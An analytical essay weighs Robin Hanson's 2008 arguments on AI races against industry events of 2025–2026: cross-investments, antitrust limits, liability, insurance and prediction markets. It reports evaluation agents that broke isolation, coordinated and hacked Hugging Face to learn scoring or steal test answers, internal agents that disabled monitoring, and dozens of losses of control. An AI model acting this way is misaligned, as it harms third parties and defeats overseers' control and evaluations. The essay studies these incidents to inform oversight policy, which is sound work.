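Hanson's first remedies for a very unequal race were deliberate measures, including buying shares, an idea he took from his board game. AI companies and their suppliers now own large stakes in one another. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, though later funding rounds will have changed that share. Court documents obtained by The New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic in stages. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In February 2026, Amazon and Nvidia joined SoftBank in a $110 billion investment in OpenAI.

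Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have thus all backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them some reason to want neither company ruined. But the two companies do not own each other, so each still gains nothing when the other does well. Google most resembles one of Hanson's players, since it competes directly with Anthropic and owns part of it. Suppose again that the winner takes a prize worth 100. Google receives 100 if it wins and 14 if Anthropic wins, so its 14% stake reduces the difference between winning and losing to Anthropic from 100 to 86. The difference was only 40 when each side owned 30% of the other. Google also has no vote that it could use to call anything off.

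These investments mostly fund more competition. When Microsoft invested in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and a developer that raises money from Nvidia spends much of it on Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD went further and offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, as OpenAI installed more AMD hardware. Suppliers profit when developers compete hard, so they have little reason to make the race less intense.

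Larger stakes would face legal obstacles. Competition authorities generally want rivals to compete, and a company that owns much of its rival may compete less, which is why Hanson liked the idea. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. That November, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the case over Google's search monopoly. The department dropped the request four months later, citing the risk of unintended consequences.

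### Joining together

OpenAI once promised something close to Hanson's first remedy. In its 2018 charter, it expressed concern that the late stages of AI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

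An obvious weakness of the promise was that OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough. By late 2026, some serious forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers within about two years, and Anthropic was at or near the front. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard. They had come closest to merging in November 2023, though not because of the promise. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI's directors, after dismissing chief executive Sam Altman, approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about running a combined company. Amodei declined, and Altman was back within days.

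A hostile bid also failed. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which its board rejected. A year later SpaceX absorbed xAI. The merger gave an AI developer the resources of a rocket company but did not change the number of AI developers. Musk already controlled both companies, so nobody had to trust a rival, which makes the merger poor evidence for Hanson's remedy.

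### Weaker agreements

Limited cooperation has been easier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This is useful, but only a small part of the sharing Hanson had in mind. Companies can warn each other about dangerous flaws to everybody's benefit and with little disadvantage to themselves, but a leader that shared a better training method would narrow the race and lose its advantage.

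Cooperation to slow the race is harder. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business). They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

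An allegation does not prove that companies made an agreement, and several executives can say the same thing in public without making one. But a binding promise among competitors to produce less, or later, is close to the centre of what antitrust law forbids, even if they have good reasons. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to exchange test results, but it probably could not protect an agreement to stop training.

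Hanson expected such remedies to fail mainly because of distrust. Distrust was a large part of the reason, particularly for the mergers that never happened. But his post did not consider antitrust law, which treats reduced competition as a harm to customers. The two obstacles also reinforce each other, because companies that cannot legally make a binding agreement have to rely on each other's goodwill, and these companies have little of it.

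### Companies that began as safety projects

In these respects, AI resembles other expensive industries with a few large sellers, but the founders of several AI companies had motives other than profit. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that, if nobody could stop AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, to benefit humanity without having to earn a return. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing power and released ChatGPT in 2022.

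Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By November 2025 he was less strict about this, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI along the way.

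In each case people who did not trust an existing project to win started another. Their distrust made the race more equal by adding competitors, whereas Hanson had thought of distrust as an obstacle to making a race more equal. It also made the competition harder to end, because a company that believes its rivals are dangerous has a reason to stay even at a loss, while one that only wants profit can accept a good price and leave.

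These companies also do not sell everything they can build. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

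The arrangement has become routine. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, described one model for general use and one for cybersecurity work. According to Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, the two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and customers must pass a verification programme to get it. The caution may well be justified, but it means that a private company decides which banks, laboratories and governments get the more capable version. Comparisons between developers do not show this kind of inequality.

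### A contest between countries

Governments have made the race look more like the total war that Hanson warned about in 2008. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used these data centres to get access to Nvidia hardware they could not import. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). President Donald Trump told reporters that month that AI guardrails were acceptable as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

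This is still some way from total war, since the two countries trade and Americans can download Chinese models. But every remedy in Hanson's post was a way to make the race more equal, and the US government is trying to make this part of it less equal. It may not succeed. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for the model in the table above, and a country that cannot buy hardware has a strong reason to learn to make it.

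## Whether developers' own incentives keep AI systems under control

Hanson expected developers to want obedient AIs whoever led the race, because they would lose the profits from a rebellious AI and might be the first it hurt. Events in 2026 suggest this motive is real but too weak to keep AI systems under control. In July OpenAI lost control of a large group of its own agents, which broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training since then, but only for weeks.

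### Who pays for a disaster

Hanson saw a gap in this argument, because most of the damage from a very destructive AI would fall on outsiders. He thought liability, insurance or regulation might close it, and that the main danger would then be the few leaders who most underestimate the risk.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so nobody should release it. But a company that can lose at most $50 billion has an expected loss of only $0.5 billion, so it releases the model even if it judges the risk correctly.

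In "Wrapping Up", Hanson compared AIs to pit bulls. He would let people raise pit bulls only if they could pay for any injuries to the neighbours, even if they expected their dogs to behave. He thought AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for the harm their creations might plausibly do. Insurers who feared a large claim would insist on tests, and on slower development if the tests went badly.

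In the illustration, an insurer that covered the whole loss would charge at least $5 billion, and the developer would not release the model. But if the insurer wrongly put the risk at 0.1%, the premium could be as low as $0.5 billion and the developer would release it. Insurance cannot correct a developer's underestimate of the risk if the insurer makes the same mistake. Hanson recognized this problem, and he read Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger.

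A second difficulty is that nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. The developer would be bankrupt, or the courts might no longer work. Hanson's answer, in a later post called *Foom Liability*, was to punish near misses. Developers would be strictly liable, which means they would pay even if they had been careful, as the owner of a pet tiger does. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

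where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. These include deliberate deception by the AI, theft, negligent monitoring by the owner, and the AI fighting its owner for control.

If M and H are both $10 million and F is 2, the developer owes $20 million with no warning signs, $320 million with four and $5.12 billion with all eight. Yudkowsky said he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. LawAI, a legal research institute, also favours punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophes.

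The plan's weakness is that it gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Most of the evidence about how an AI behaves inside a company belongs to that company, so the penalties would work only if rules also forced disclosure.

### The most mistaken developer

Better incentives do little to stop a leader who sincerely misjudges the danger. Suppose ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging it badly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With three developers, it would be about 27%. Adding competitors can therefore increase the chance of an accident even as it makes the race more equal.

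Real developers' mistakes are correlated because the developers hire from the same small group of people and use similar methods. This raises both the chance that they all judge correctly and the chance that they all judge wrongly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the mistaken leader would probably mean well. On 9 December 2008 Hanson wrote that people react more strongly to tragedies that somebody intended, and so probably worry too much about malice and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky replied that people kept asking about terrorists building an AI when they should have asked how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default. He worried most about researchers who were skilled enough to make progress but did not understand the danger. He hoped to outnumber them, partly by having mathematical prodigies read Overcoming Bias at fifteen.

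In "AI Risk, Again", written in 2023 after ChatGPT alarmed many people, Hanson was fairly relaxed even about failures of control. The heads of companies and governments already take more for themselves than owners and citizens would like, and sometimes stage coups, but competition keeps this tolerable. Hanson thought people could live with AIs that took two or four times as much as these leaders do, and with an occasional coup inside one venture, as long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

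That condition now looks doubtful, because three companies lead the industry and two of them have around a billion users each. A failure at one of them could affect far more people than a coup at an ordinary company.

### Can a weak AI show how a strong one will behave?

Hanson wanted developers to test their creatures' values and slow down when necessary. Yudkowsky answered that testing was not a solution because the context was "not i.i.d.", meaning that the cases do not all come from the same source. Testing shows how an AI behaves in situations like the tests. Its situation is very different once people can no longer switch it off, so good behaviour before then is little evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

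Hanson asked why watching creatures develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing about their later values. In 2023 he added that the next great economic transition would probably take about ten years, long enough for ordinary testing to catch problems. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he had also argued that research on employees and other agents does not show that cleverer ones are harder to control. But that research is about people supervising people, and even the cleverest employee is not much quicker than a good manager.

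The evidence so far partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is the trend Yudkowsky feared. But OpenAI noticed it before a catastrophe, and Hanson had told AI Impacts to expect concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In 2023 he still preferred to continue as before and work harder on control when serious problems appeared. Such problems have now appeared, so his argument no longer supports waiting.

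Hanson also thought persuasion could do more than Yudkowsky allowed, even if the missing mathematics was essential. He replied that if Yudkowsky convinced most others the problem was that hard, many of them would work on it and hold back until they had a solution. He thought avoiding academic credentials, as Yudkowsky did, was about the worst way to convince them.

### Would AIs keep human institutions?

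Even if no single AI took over, Yudkowsky thought AIs might jointly exclude humans from their legal and economic system. In the comments on "Wrapping Up", he argued that human economies depend on an evolved sense of honour, and that truly selfish people would need far more policing, as in failed states where the police stop buses to collect bribes. He argued that AIs would avoid this problem because they could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. Removing the slow and defenceless humans would then be a "trivial coordination problem".

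In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more. So he stood by his view that AIs would protect the institutions that kept the peace among them. He also asked why an AI that nobody designed to be friendly must be completely selfish.

But Hanson weakened his own case the same day, in "Two Visions of Heritage". He wrote that future creatures would not enforce property rights that gave most income to a few "ancients", meaning people like us who had lived on. He thought they would probably respect more limited rights, such as rights to land, and that even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty. Yudkowsky asked how the poor majority would replace the old legal system. This is a good question, because creatures that can cancel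 some old rights without losing the rest can presumably cancel the others too. Hanson needs to explain why they would stop while humans still had enough to live on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which lasted several days.

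According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In both accounts, the agents pursued a result by means that nobody had approved, though neither motive looks much like rebellion.

The incident fits the gap in Hanson's argument, since the agents attacked the systems of a company that had not made them. Hundreds of agents also organised themselves without institutions such as courts or contracts, which supports Yudkowsky's view that coordination is easy for AIs. But these agents came from one developer and had much the same goal. AIs with competing owners might find coordination harder.

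Hanson expected failures to come mainly from poor judgement, but the facts of this case are in dispute. OpenAI evidently put too much trust in the testing environment it had built to isolate the agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed, and went ahead anyway. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, OpenAI not only judged poorly but also lacked enough incentive to act on the risks it knew about.

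Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's but smaller, and The Decoder wrote that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Hanson thought the problem lay with the few worst leaders, but these incidents suggest that typical leaders also overestimate their control.

An older comparison of companies' practices supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for eight developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no developer scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very powerful AI.

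### Lawsuits and disclosure

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, and asks for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, which OpenAI takes in about every two minutes. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by customer, which would make the total far larger.

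Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices, which is the more serious threat (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages delusions and violence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating too. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

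These cases could make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but only after it happens. Disclosure laws are meant to work earlier. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A break-in that injures nobody might therefore not have to be reported, although Hanson's liability plan depends on learning about such near misses. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025.

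### Slowing down

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in and added security controls, Kahn (2026) reported in August. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just occasional decisions to slow down.

Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description seems fair, given how quickly Google had caught up that autumn.

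The delay is good evidence that a leading developer will give up something for safety. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the step but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

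Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that such a wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The wait probably has more effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

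Hanson predicted that if all projects agreed the problem was very serious, they would take nearly the right amount of care. Amodei thinks it is serious, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden but gets only a share of the small benefit. Hanson's prediction does not account for this. Antitrust law also makes it harder for the companies to slow down together.

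### What insurers will cover

Insurance has not yet played the role Hanson gave it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies could adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and how those practices could become cheaper and better understood. But some large insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Specialists and start-ups are filling some of the gaps. Trout works at one of these start-ups, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

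The new policies mostly suit ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of the damage in the first illustration. Neither the California law nor the European one requires developers to buy insurance.

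Insured companies may also take less care, because someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses this problem, how much insurers do to counter it, and the overconfidence of AI founders. An overconfident founder will think any fair premium is too high, so voluntary insurance is likely to leave out the people Hanson worried about most.

### Prediction markets

Hanson's preferred remedy for overconfident leaders was the prediction market. He had helped design such markets for the software company Xanadu and for American defence and intelligence research agencies. Google has used internal markets to forecast events such as product launches. But no developer appears to have delayed, changed or cancelled an AI model because of a market price.

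*Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) still discusses markets that guide companies' decisions as a long-term vision. It also discusses a new Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime. Public markets have further problems with AI safety because a developer's employees, who know the most about its models, generally may not trade on company secrets, and because a winning bet on human extinction would be worthless.

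Smaller accidents would be a better subject for betting. The more than 80 losses of control at one company are close to the series of similar cases that Hanson wanted for a fair test. Traders could bet on how many such incidents the next model will cause during testing, and a developer could postpone a release if the price rose too high. But someone would have to publish the true number, and California alleges that OpenAI has refused to give even the state a full account of its incidents.
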